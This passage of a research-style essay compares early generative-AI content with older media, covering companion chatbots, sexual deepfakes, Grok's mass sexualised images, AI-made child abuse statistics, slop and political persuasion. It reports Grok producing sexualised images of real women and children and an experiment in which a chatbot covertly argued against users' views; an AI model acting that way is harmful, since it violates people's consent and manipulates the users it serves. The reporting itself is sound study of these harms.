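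Replika, which launched in 2017, offered a single chatbot as a friend and later sold romantic and sexual conversation to paying subscribers. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data, partly because it did not check users' ages. The company removed the sexual features for everyone, and many users reacted as if they had lost a partner. Seven weeks later it restored the features for people who had signed up before February.

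Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, lets people talk to invented or famous characters, including one called Guy Best Friend, with 95 million interactions. According to one August 2025 estimate, it had 20 to 28 million monthly users, about 53% of them under 25. It banned pornography from the start, but users still formed intense romantic attachments, and parents sued the company after the suicides of teenagers who had used it. In November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended conversations to people under 18.

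The makers of the main assistants were generally stricter. In 2025 Anthropic's rules prohibited sexually explicit content, and Google's prohibited material made for sexual gratification. Meta's internal guidelines had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but Meta removed that passage after Reuters reported on it. Elon Musk's company xAI was more permissive, and in the summer of 2025 it gave its chatbot, Grok, a flirtatious animated companion and a "Spicy" mode for making images and video.

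In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. He defended the plan against immediate criticism (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). The company delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The objectors feared that sexual chatbots would encourage unhealthy attachments and that children would get past the age checks.

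According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. It also said it was concentrating on other products, the same reason it had just given for closing Sora. Both explanations are plausible, and the second would apply even if erotica were harmless.

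The plan still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company tightened its rules for children in August, when it began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. Two months later, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested this version and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

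OpenAI's restrictions on sexual content matter more than any other company's because ChatGPT has so many users. They have probably kept sexual conversation to a smaller share of ChatGPT's use than demand alone would produce. Nobody has measured how many of the people OpenAI turns away go to Grok, companion apps or open-weight models. No major provider publishes the share of its conversations that are sexual, so the role-play figures are only a rough substitute.

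### Companionship and loneliness among the young

In the largest recent survey on AI companions, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports a similar result from an 11-country survey for Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, in which more than a third had an AI companion.

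In an earlier American survey of 1,060 teenagers, 73% had used an AI companion at least once, and just over half used one at least a few times a month. That is much higher than 33%, but the survey defined AI companions broadly. Even the 33% includes anyone who has tried AI companionship, and most of them were unimpressed. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

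Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot show that AI caused it. Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, or talking to a chatbot may take up time that would have gone to friends. Or a third factor may cause both the loneliness and the AI use. Gallup found, for example, that young people with no trusted adult outside the family were much more likely to lack friendships of every kind, and they might also be more likely to confide in an AI. A survey that questions each person only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

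In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

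Few of these participants were using AI as a friend, and 84% said they used it most often for productivity. If the result is right, ordinary help from AI can make people lonelier by removing small reasons to talk to someone. Counting companionship messages would miss this effect, just as counting harmful posts would have missed Facebook's effect on students.

The evidence is tentative. The main effect on loneliness was small, and an effect at least that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if AI had no effect. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who give up a technology for two weeks may expect to feel better. The experiment did not test companion apps, so it does not show whether they reduce or deepen loneliness.

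### The case for AI as entertainment

*AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) argues that researchers underrate entertainment as a use of AI because they think of AI as a tool for work. The paper points out that a technology's main use can differ from what its name suggests. People now spend little of their time on social media socializing, and they no longer use phones mainly for calls.

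Kommers and Holtzman's evidence comes largely from young people. When the American survey asked teenagers why they used AI companions, the most common answer, given by 30%, was that it was entertaining. In a British survey of 1,000 people aged 9 to 17, a quarter used chatbots for fun or escapism. Kommers and Holtzman also cite Neuro-sama, an AI character who sings and chats to viewers, and whose channel was for a time the most popular on the streaming site Twitch, with 165,268 paying subscribers.

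Kommers and Holtzman also argue that entertainment will become a main source of income for AI companies, which have spent so much on computing that selling tools for work may not bring in enough revenue. What earns money will then shape what the companies build. Kommers and Holtzman say researchers are unprepared for this because they measure both the benefits and the harms of AI's intelligence but only the harms of its cultural products. For example, there are tests for whether a chatbot's story is offensive, but few for whether it is worth reading. Kommers and Holtzman propose judging AI entertainment partly by whether it helps people find meaning, form an identity and connect with others.

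Games and role-play were only 0.4% of messages in OpenAI's figures, which seems to contradict the first step, but entertainment is probably a good deal more common than that. OpenAI classified messages by topic, not motive. Somebody who asks about a film star's divorce to pass the time on a train is being entertained, but the classifier would file the question under seeking information. ChatGPT's data also omit people who watch AI-made videos on social media without opening a chatbot. The surveys of teenagers can't show how common entertainment is among adults.

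Their evidence from a five-week study is weaker. Participants' motivation to use AI for entertainment rose by about 30%, compared with 20% for practical purposes. But the researchers prompted participants to use a particular AI system every day, so the results are of little help in explaining why people use chatbots unprompted.

Events so far have not supported the forecast about income. Kommers and Holtzman gave Sora as an example in January 2026, but in March OpenAI, the largest seller of chatbots, closed Sora and shelved erotica in the same week. It cut back on entertainment when it could have invested more. The forecast is about the coming years, so it could still prove correct, and companies with fewer business customers may choose differently.

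### Uses that have already lost share

Three respectable types of use lost share on ChatGPT between 2024 and 2025. Work fell by 20 percentage points, writing by 12 and technical help by 7. All three still grew in volume. The growth in work and non-work messages implies that total messages rose almost sixfold, so writing messages roughly quadrupled and technical ones more than doubled. The donated histories cover a longer period and show a similar change. Writing and technical help dominated the first months, but guidance and information had replaced them by 2025. In Brazil, writing briefly exceeded 40% of conversations, then fell sharply.

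The fall in programming on ChatGPT is probably due to programmers moving to specialised coding tools, including systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Few of the requests made through these tools appear in ChatGPT's consumer data. Programming was common on Claude, and *State of AI* found that it drove the largest growth in the amount of text people sent to models through OpenRouter. A historian who had only ChatGPT's figures could wrongly conclude that people lost interest in coding with AI while it was becoming one of the technology's most important uses.

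Sexual role-play has probably also fallen as a share of all language model use since 2019. About a third of AI Dungeon's stories were explicit in 2021, when few members of the public besides its players could talk to a language model. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and games and role-play of all kinds made up 0.4% of messages. The comparison is rough, because AI Dungeon was a game of make-believe and ChatGPT limits sexual content. The likely cause of the fall is that people found many other things to do, which also reduced the sexual share of searches on Excite. The number of people role-playing with AI has almost certainly grown, since Character.AI alone had at least 20 million users a month.

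## Sexual deepfakes and mass-produced AI content

Sexual deepfakes show a real person, nearly always a woman or girl, who did not agree to appear in them, whereas sexual role-play with a chatbot usually involves invented characters. Sexual deepfakes are one of the oldest popular uses of generative AI. On 2 November 2017, five years before ChatGPT, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos.

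### Deeptrace's count of 2019

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection tools, made the first large count. Its report, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), found 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, 96% of them pornographic. Websites that carried only pornographic deepfakes hosted 13,254 of the videos, and the biggest ordinary pornography sites hosted 802. Videos on the four largest specialist sites had drawn 134 million views. The total had almost doubled from 7,964 in December 2018, but the pornographic share had not changed (IEEE Spectrum, *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*).

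The 96% figure is probably too high, because Deeptrace searched more thoroughly for pornography than for anything else. It counted every video on the largest specialist sites. On YouTube it counted only channels devoted to deepfakes, because searching for the word returned too many videos that merely discussed them, so it missed comic face-swaps on ordinary channels. It also missed anything people shared on Facebook or in private messages, and it used only English-language sources.

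The count also left out still pictures, such as the fake nudes that an app called DeepNude began making from photographs of clothed women in June 2019. The app's website received 545,162 visits that month.

Its description of the victims is even less reliable. Ajder and colleagues found that 99% of the women in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment. But they looked up professions in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers well-known people and would not have included a former girlfriend or a classmate.

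In 2023 Security Hero, a company that reviews security products, counted 95,820 deepfake videos and classed 98% as pornographic. If this count is even roughly comparable to the one from four years earlier, the pornographic share barely changed while the number of videos grew more than sixfold. Both counts cover only deepfake videos, so they don't measure how much of all AI-made material is sexual.

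### Grok's images on X

Until the end of 2025, people who wanted sexual deepfakes mostly had to look for a specialist site or app. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok then brought them to X, a large social network where it has a public account. Users could reply to somebody's photograph with a request to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared an AI-made picture of himself in a bikini, and Grok then received a large number of requests to undress women and children.

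The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, each estimated how many were sexual.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
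|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether a picture was sexual, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. The campaign group also used AI to sort its sample, and counted 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a sample that large, the sampling error in the 65% is less than a percentage point, so the gap between the two estimates comes mainly from differences in what each counted.

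The figure for children is less precise. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that count up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither definition depends on whether the person in the picture was real or had consented, so Musk's own bikini picture would count under the broader one. But many of the victims were certainly real. Conger and colleagues found altered pictures of influencers, musicians and actresses, as well as of people who appeared to be ordinary users. One woman demanded that a sexualised image of her be deleted and wrote that she had not given permission for it. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the targets ranged from performers on the adult site OnlyFans to a deputy prime minister.

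The number of sexual images on X jumped. The lower estimate, 1.8 million sexual images, is nearly six times the number of images of any kind that Grok posted in the nine days before New Year. Nobody measured what share of the images were sexual before 31 December, so it is unclear how much that share changed.

Grok's sexualised images were still a small part of what people were making with AI. In the spring of 2025 Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that ChatGPT users had made more than 700 million images in the week after a new image generator came out, about 100 million a day. The two estimates for Grok work out to 200,000 to 270,000 sexualised images a day at the height of the episode, less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's daily figure. The comparison is crude, because it uses each company's busiest days, which fell in different years. But in 2018 hardly anyone outside a laboratory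 or a film studio was making realistic synthetic pictures of people except for pornography. Sexual deepfakes have almost certainly become a far smaller share of AI-made images since then, even though their number has grown enormously.

### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, keeps the longest-running count of AI-made abuse material. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* covers 2024 and 2025. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for reports of all kinds.

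| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made images | about 7,000 | about 4,500 |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Reports with realistic AI-made material | 193 | 491 |
| All confirmed reports | 291,730 | 312,030 |
| AI's share of reports | 0.07% | 0.16% |

The 2024 image count is the charity's two-year total of 15,036 minus the other figures. In October 2026, newspapers reported that analysts had found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of the year, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the 2025 figure as 4,512. But that figure was about a third lower than the 2024 count, apparently because offenders had turned to video. If analysts find images at the same rate in the second half of 2026, the year's total will be about 12,600, nearly three times the 2025 count but less than twice the 2024 count.

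The rise in video was the more serious change. According to IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 65% of the AI-made videos fell into the most severe of British law's three categories of abuse material, compared with 43% of other abuse videos.

AI material has therefore grown in both volume and share, though it still accounted for about one in 640 reports in 2025. One report can cover a page with hundreds of images, so AI's share of images may be different. The counts also depend on where the analysts look, as IWF acknowledges, and exclude material that offenders keep on their own computers.

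Girls appear in 98% of the 2026 images for which analysts recorded age and sex, and IWF says some of the children were under two. Many images use the faces or bodies of real children. A separate service, Report Remove, lets British children ask for help when a sexual picture of them is circulating. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of faked or altered pictures, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Those figures include pictures altered without AI, and greater awareness of the service may account for part of the increase.

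### Removal duties, bans and blocks

The main American response is the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025 and made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, real or synthetic, without their consent. This ban took effect at once, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. Platforms had a year to prepare for the second part, which since 19 May 2026 has required them to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, along with any identical copies they know of.

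The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. FTC (2026) describes a complaints website and letters to 15 companies, including X, Meta and Snapchat. The agency later wrote to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which make people in photographs appear naked. These companies appeared to give victims no way to request removal, and the agency warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. These actions don't show how many images have been removed or how quickly.

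Even full enforcement would leave gaps in the Act's protection. A victim has to discover the image before the Act can help. The Act covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it would not apply to most pictures of women in bikinis, which made up much of the Grok episode. It also restricts only what people publish and does not regulate the tools that generate the images.

Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to make child abuse material, with penalties of up to five years in prison, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (2026). In December 2025 the government also promised to ban nudify tools. The IWF wants further measures, including compulsory safety tests before companies release a model. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments agreed that, from 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act will ban AI systems that make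 non-consensual sexual images. It is much too early to measure the results of these measures. The IWF's count of abuse images rose in the first half of 2026, but the IWF searches worldwide, so its count is a poor test of one country's law.

Such bans are hard to draft. Minnesota passed its own law against nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it in July 2026. Masnick has no sympathy for xAI or for people who use such apps, but he argues in *nudify* that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

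X made the fastest change. On 8 January 2026 it restricted Grok's image generation to paying users, and the number of images dropped sharply. On 14 January it said Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website continued to make sexual images in private, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the app was still undressing real people.

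Moving the pictures out of public view helped somewhat, since strangers and colleagues could no longer see them under the victim's own posts. But it is not known how many people switched to the app instead, a figure xAI could count but has not published.

### Where the images went

The early history of deepfakes is better evidence of displacement. Reddit closed the original forum on 7 February 2018, and somebody registered the first website for pornographic deepfakes that same month. By the summer of 2019, such sites hosted 94% of the pornographic deepfakes that Ajder and colleagues found. Reddit had no control over these sites, just as John Brinkley's old gatekeeper had no control over him after he moved to Mexico. DeepNude followed a similar course. Its makers withdrew it within days of a critical article, saying the world was not ready, but other people repackaged the software and two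 new paid services appeared. The makers then sold the original to an anonymous buyer.

By the time of the Grok episode, there were many other tools for making sexual deepfakes. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudify sites in 2025 and found that together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and might be earning up to $36 million a year. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X went well beyond Grok. He quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, and says that X blocked his organisation's research into such material.

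Open-weight models are the hardest to control. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. IWF analysts say offenders immediately started using the open video models released in 2025, and suggest this may be one reason for the jump in videos.

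This evidence doesn't prove that blocks at the large companies caused the growth elsewhere, because nobody has published comparable counts from before and after a block. Most of the growth more likely came from people who had never used Grok or ChatGPT for this purpose.

### How much new content AI makes

Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025. The IWF's analysts worry that the label encourages people to dismiss AI abuse images as crude fakes, when offenders may spend months learning to make them convincing.

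Slop is also hard to count because it is low-quality by definition, and software can't easily assess quality. Software can estimate whether AI wrote an article, so the published figures measure AI-made content, an unknown share of which is slop.

| New content | AI-made share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| English-language web articles (Graphite) | about 50% | May 2025 |
| Long LinkedIn posts in English (Originality.ai) | 54% | October 2024 |
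| Short videos that YouTube showed a new account (Kapwing) | 21% | Late 2025 |
| Songs sent to the streaming service Deezer | 34% | November 2025 |

All four organisations have a commercial interest in the subject. Graphite advises companies on appearing in search results, Originality.ai sells AI detection, Kapwing sells video-editing software and Deezer sells music.

The most detailed study is Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), which ran 65,000 articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through an AI detector. In Graphite's tests, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT existed and missed 0.6% of articles written by GPT-4o. If the true AI share is t, the detector should therefore flag 0.994t + 0.042(1 − t) of all articles. A flagged share of 50% then implies a true share of about 48%, so errors of this size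 barely change the estimate.

The sample is a bigger problem, because many newspapers keep their articles out of Common Crawl, which leaves it with too little professional journalism. The detector may also do worse on text from newer models or text that a person has edited.

By Graphite's measure, AI's share rose quickly after ChatGPT's release, passed half in November 2024 and then stopped growing. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, found that growth had also slowed by late 2024, when AI had written or substantially changed up to an estimated 24% of the text in company press releases. Because the two studies used different methods, AI's share of writing probably did level off for a time. But neither has data after mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In music, AI's share kept growing.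 It was 10% of new songs on Deezer in January 2025 and had more than tripled by November.

People encounter much less of this material than its share of output suggests. Graphite found that AI wrote only 14% of the articles that appeared in Google's results. On Deezer, AI-made songs were a third of new songs but only about 0.5% of plays. The company judged up to 70% of those plays to be fraudulent, generated by software to collect royalties, so real people playing AI-made songs may account for as little as 0.15% of all plays.

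Video may be different, since an algorithm picks what people see next. Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos were AI-made. A new account has no viewing history to shape its recommendations, so regular users may see more or less.

The money goes to a small number of channels. Kapwing looked at the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country, about 15,000 channels, and found 278 that carried nothing but slop. Together they had 63 billion views, and Kapwing estimated their advertising income at $117 million a year, an average of about $420,000 each. The estimate for the most-viewed one, an Indian channel about a monkey, was $4.25 million. Most other channels that post AI videos in bulk probably earn little or nothing, as the maker of the *Simpsons* recaps did for most uploads. YouTube also profits from slop, because it keeps part of the advertising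 money.

### arXiv's two-paper limit

On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a free archive where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Volunteer moderators check submissions for basic relevance and quality. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv called the limit a stopgap.

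Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). That was 4.4% more than in September. Doubling in two years requires growth of 2.9% a month, which would have put October's total at about 41,500. The actual figure was slightly higher, but October is also a day longer than September.

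This is partly because the limit applies to each submitter, so it removes papers only from people who would otherwise have sent more than two. Suppose 30,000 people submit in a month. If 28,000 of them send one paper each and 2,000 send six, the total is 40,000. The limit cuts the second group's papers from 12,000 to 4,000 and the total to 32,000. But if the 2,000 send three each, the limit removes only 2,000 papers, and a modest rise in the number of submitters is enough to replace them. A research group can also get around the limit by having its co-authors take turns submitting.

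Limiting the heaviest users was not enough to stop the total from growing to a record in October, the limit's first month. The total might have been even higher without the limit, though, and moderators may have received fewer batches of near-identical papers from one person. The growth also does not show how many of the new papers are slop, since AI helps people write good ones too.

### The Sora app

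OpenAI's Sora app is a useful test of whether people tire of AI-made content. It opened on 30 September 2025 to invited users in the United States and Canada, who could put themselves or consenting friends into the videos they made. It passed a million downloads in less than five days, faster than ChatGPT had.

Downloads began to fall within three months. The market-research firm Appfigures estimated that they fell by 32% in December and by another 45% in January 2026, to 1.2 million. November's downloads were unusually high because the app had just come to Android phones, but downloads normally rise around Christmas, when people get new phones. The Wall Street Journal reported that the number of users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000. OpenAI announced the closure in March and shut the app down on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after the launch.

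People had started leaving the Sora app well before OpenAI gave up on it, so the decision to save computing power can't explain the decline. Fading novelty is one possible reason, but there are others. In the first days users made many videos of famous cartoon characters, until OpenAI gave the characters' owners more control, which took away much of the fun. Videos made with Sora could also reach a bigger audience on TikTok or YouTube than in the app.

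The appeal of a separate app that showed only AI videos faded. AI videos themselves remained common elsewhere, as Kapwing's test account suggests, and people could still make them with tools from Google and xAI. The parallel with the cinema of attractions is therefore incomplete. Sora lost its audience before it became clear whether its users would move on to making videos that told stories.

### Political advertisements and covert persuasion

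Politicians found a steadier use for AI video in campaign advertising. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that the $187 million was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The multiple is so large mainly because campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024. AI-made advertisements were just under 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact projected in 2025 for all political advertising in the 2026 election cycle. Campaigns paid the $187 million to show the advertisements, and most of it would have gone to broadcasters and platforms however the advertisements were made.

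By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. About 90% came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, and Fortune reported that more than 70% did not disclose the AI use. Many used AI only in place of stock footage, which does not deceive anyone about anything important. Others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue.

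Spending does not measure influence. The best recent evidence on AI persuasion comes from a chatbot experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), which tested the common fear that an assistant people use every day could slowly shift their opinions without their noticing. For some of the 3,160 participants, the chatbot argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

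The most likely reason for the difference is that a covert persuader gets few chances to persuade, because most of what people ask an assistant has nothing to do with economic policy, whereas an open debate is entirely about it. If so, the covert effect could be larger for people who discuss politics with a chatbot every day, or for topics that come up more often.

Mediaset's light entertainment also moved Italian votes by about one point. Even an effect that small could matter in a close election if a company's assistant reached most of a country's voters, although an opinion about one policy is easier to change than a vote. The 21-point effect is harder to apply outside an experiment, because voters would first have to agree to argue with a machine. Neither figure applies to the advertisements of 2026, which could not answer a viewer's objections.

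## Which early content lasted, and what that allows us to forecast

Generative AI is too young to show which of its early uses will last, so a forecast has to draw on older media. The table lists the best-documented types of content and the main evidence for each.

| Type of content | Medium | Pattern | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and wonder stories | Print | Lasting in volume, share unknown | Weak: Hill, Mayhew |
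| Witch-hunting manual | Print | Delayed harm | Moderate: Doten-Snitker and colleagues |
| Aretino's erotic dialogues | Print | Displaced across a border | Moderate, but a single book: Wolfe's London edition |
| Quack medicine | Radio | Displaced across a border | Strong on the move, none on volume: Brinkley's licence case |
| Incitement against minorities | Radio | Recurring, with the worst harm late | Strong on harm: Wang, Yanagizawa-Drott |
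| Violence | Television | Lasting, after a slow start | Strong: Smythe, Gerbner and colleagues |
| Rigged quizzes | Television | Passing | Moderate: congressional hearings |
| Light entertainment | Italian television | Delayed harm | Moderate: Durante and colleagues |
| Pornography | Web | Share fell, then lasting | Strong for 1997–99, moderate since: Spink and colleagues, Ofcom |
| Hostile comments | Social media | Lasting | Moderate: Avalle and colleagues |
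| Small talk among friends | Social media | Share fell, partly displaced to private messaging | Weak: Pear Analytics |
| Sexual deepfakes | Generative AI | Displaced, with volume still rising | Moderate: Ajder and colleagues |

Only one of these twelve types, the rigged quiz, was a passing phase, which counts against the popular view that trashy content comes first and then goes away. The true proportion of passing types is probably higher than one in twelve, because people had little reason to study content that vanished early. Only violence, pornography and hostile comments have measurements spanning 25 years or more, and researchers changed what they counted for the first two during that time.

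### Four explanations

If early content is popular because it is novel, people should lose interest as they gain experience. The Sora app fits this pattern, since its downloads began to fall within three months. But Britons who had been online since before 1997 were more likely than newcomers to visit pornographic sites. Violence became common on television only after television was no longer a novelty, and hostile comments are about as frequent now as they were on Usenet thirty years ago.

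Content may also change because later users want different things than the first users did. This explanation fits print best, since clergy and lawyers bought most of the early books, and ballads sold once poorer people could afford them. But the wider public brought more sensational material, the opposite of what people usually expect as a medium matures. On the web, the arrival of women can explain only part of the fall in the share of searches for sexual content. The explanation doesn't account for ChatGPT's shift from work to personal matters, most of which came from existing users. Nor does it account for German radio in 1933, when the political effect of the broadcasts reversed within five weeks although the listeners stayed the same.

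A third explanation is that whoever pays for a medium selects what it carries. John Brinkley's own businesses supplied more than 90% of his station's income, and sponsors told quiz producers which contestants to keep. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, apply this to chatbots. They argue that social media companies polarised people unintentionally. The companies sold advertising, so they wanted to keep users on their apps, and divisive posts did that well. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. They were live by February, and within six weeks they were earning more than $100 million a year on an annualised basis. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger is instead a gradual drift towards whatever brings users back, which for a chatbot is likely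 to be flattery.

They add that advertising also funded broadcast television, but this weakens their case. Advertising paid for Jack Benny's harmless family comedy on radio and helped to promote arguments on Facebook, so it cannot determine content by itself. One difference is that a radio sponsor attached its name to a particular programme, whereas an advertiser on a feed buys attention regardless of which posts attract it. An advertiser in ChatGPT is closer to the feed advertiser.

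Income also doesn't explain the most stable types of content in the table. Nobody made money by ranking Usenet posts, yet 5 to 9% of comments on Usenet were toxic, about the same share as on Facebook and Twitter. Violence on American television continued after programs stopped having single sponsors, and it spread to cable, which subscribers pay for. The people who ran German radio in 1933 and RTLM in 1994 wanted power more than revenue.

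The last explanation, that content changes when gatekeepers appear or vanish, accounts better for where content appears than for how much of it there is. It fits Brinkley's move to Mexico, the websites that opened when Reddit closed its deepfake forum, and the surge of political pamphlets in London after licensing broke down in 1641. But the sexual share of web searches halved while no federal indecency rule was in force, and violent genres came to dominate network evening schedules while the industry's own code forbade detailed brutality. The *Malleus* had the apparent approval of the most powerful gatekeeper in Europe.

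None of the four explains well the fall in pornography's share of web searches, or the probable fall in sexual role-play's share of language model use. In both cases other uses grew faster, as they did on mobile phones. This pattern is the most useful one for forecasting AI, though it doesn't predict volume or harm.

### Who became famous after print, radio and television

Counts of content seldom cover more than a few decades, but we can also look for long-run effects by studying whom people remember. Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2019), in *How the medium shapes the message*, analysed nearly 40,000 biographies of people with pages in at least 15 language editions of Wikipedia. Relative to world population, births of such people stayed level for over a thousand years and then rose by more than half at about the time Gutenberg began printing, though births of political and religious leaders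 showed no such jump.

Rich cities might have acquired presses early and also produced more scientists, without one causing the other. To address this, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues used each city's distance from Mainz. Printers spread outwards from Mainz, so nearer cities tended to get presses sooner. Before printing, distance from Mainz had no relation to how many famous scientists or artists were born in a city. The team predicted from distance alone whether each of 5,335 European cities had a press by 1500, then compared the predictions with the number of famous people born there up to 1550.

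On the study's logarithmic scale, having a press raised the number of famous scientists by 0.22 and of famous artists by 0.30, both well beyond what chance would explain. The estimate for political leaders was 0.13, with a standard error of 0.08, which is compatible with no effect. But the difference between the estimates for scientists and political leaders is no larger than its margin of error. The regression is good evidence that presses increased the number of famous scientists, and weaker evidence that they had a larger effect on scientists than on political leaders.

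A second test covers only the 82 or fewer cities where the dates are known, and its result is hard to believe. The estimate is that each year's delay in getting a press delayed the birth of a city's first famous scientist by 13 years, so a twenty-year delay would have meant waiting 260 years longer. Distance from Mainz is a weak predictor of dates within this small group, and estimates built on a weak predictor are often far too large.

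The study has only correlations for radio and television. In data from 1850 to 1973, countries with more sets produced more famous performers and sports players, but no more scientists, after adjusting for population and income. The comparison uses the number of sets in the year a person was born, usually decades before they became famous, so it is a rough guide at best.

The study still suggests that, over centuries, what a medium could carry mattered more than what it carried first. Theology, law and school grammar made up 42% of the editions printed before 1501, and nobody could have predicted from that list that painters and astronomers would become famous. Printing could reproduce scores, so more composers entered the historical record, but the same didn't happen for singers until technologies could carry sound. However, Wikipedia's editors decided who counts as memorable, and fame doesn't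 measure harm.

### How much five cases can prove

In each of the five older media, at least one disreputable type of early content lasted beyond the early period: crime stories in print, incitement on radio, violence on television, pornography on the web and hostile comments on social media. The simplest way to turn five out of five into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n trials, it puts the probability of another success at (s + 1) / (n + 2), which here is 6/7, or about 86%.

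The rule assumes that every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any cases are observed. Five successes in a row have probability p⁵, so observing them multiplies the weight of each value of p by p⁵. The probability of a sixth success is the average of p under these weights, which is the integral of p⁶ divided by the integral of p⁵, or (1/7)/(1/6) = 6/7. With no cases the rule gives 1/2, so the five media raise the probability from 50% to about 86%. There is still a 5% chance that the true rate is below 61%.

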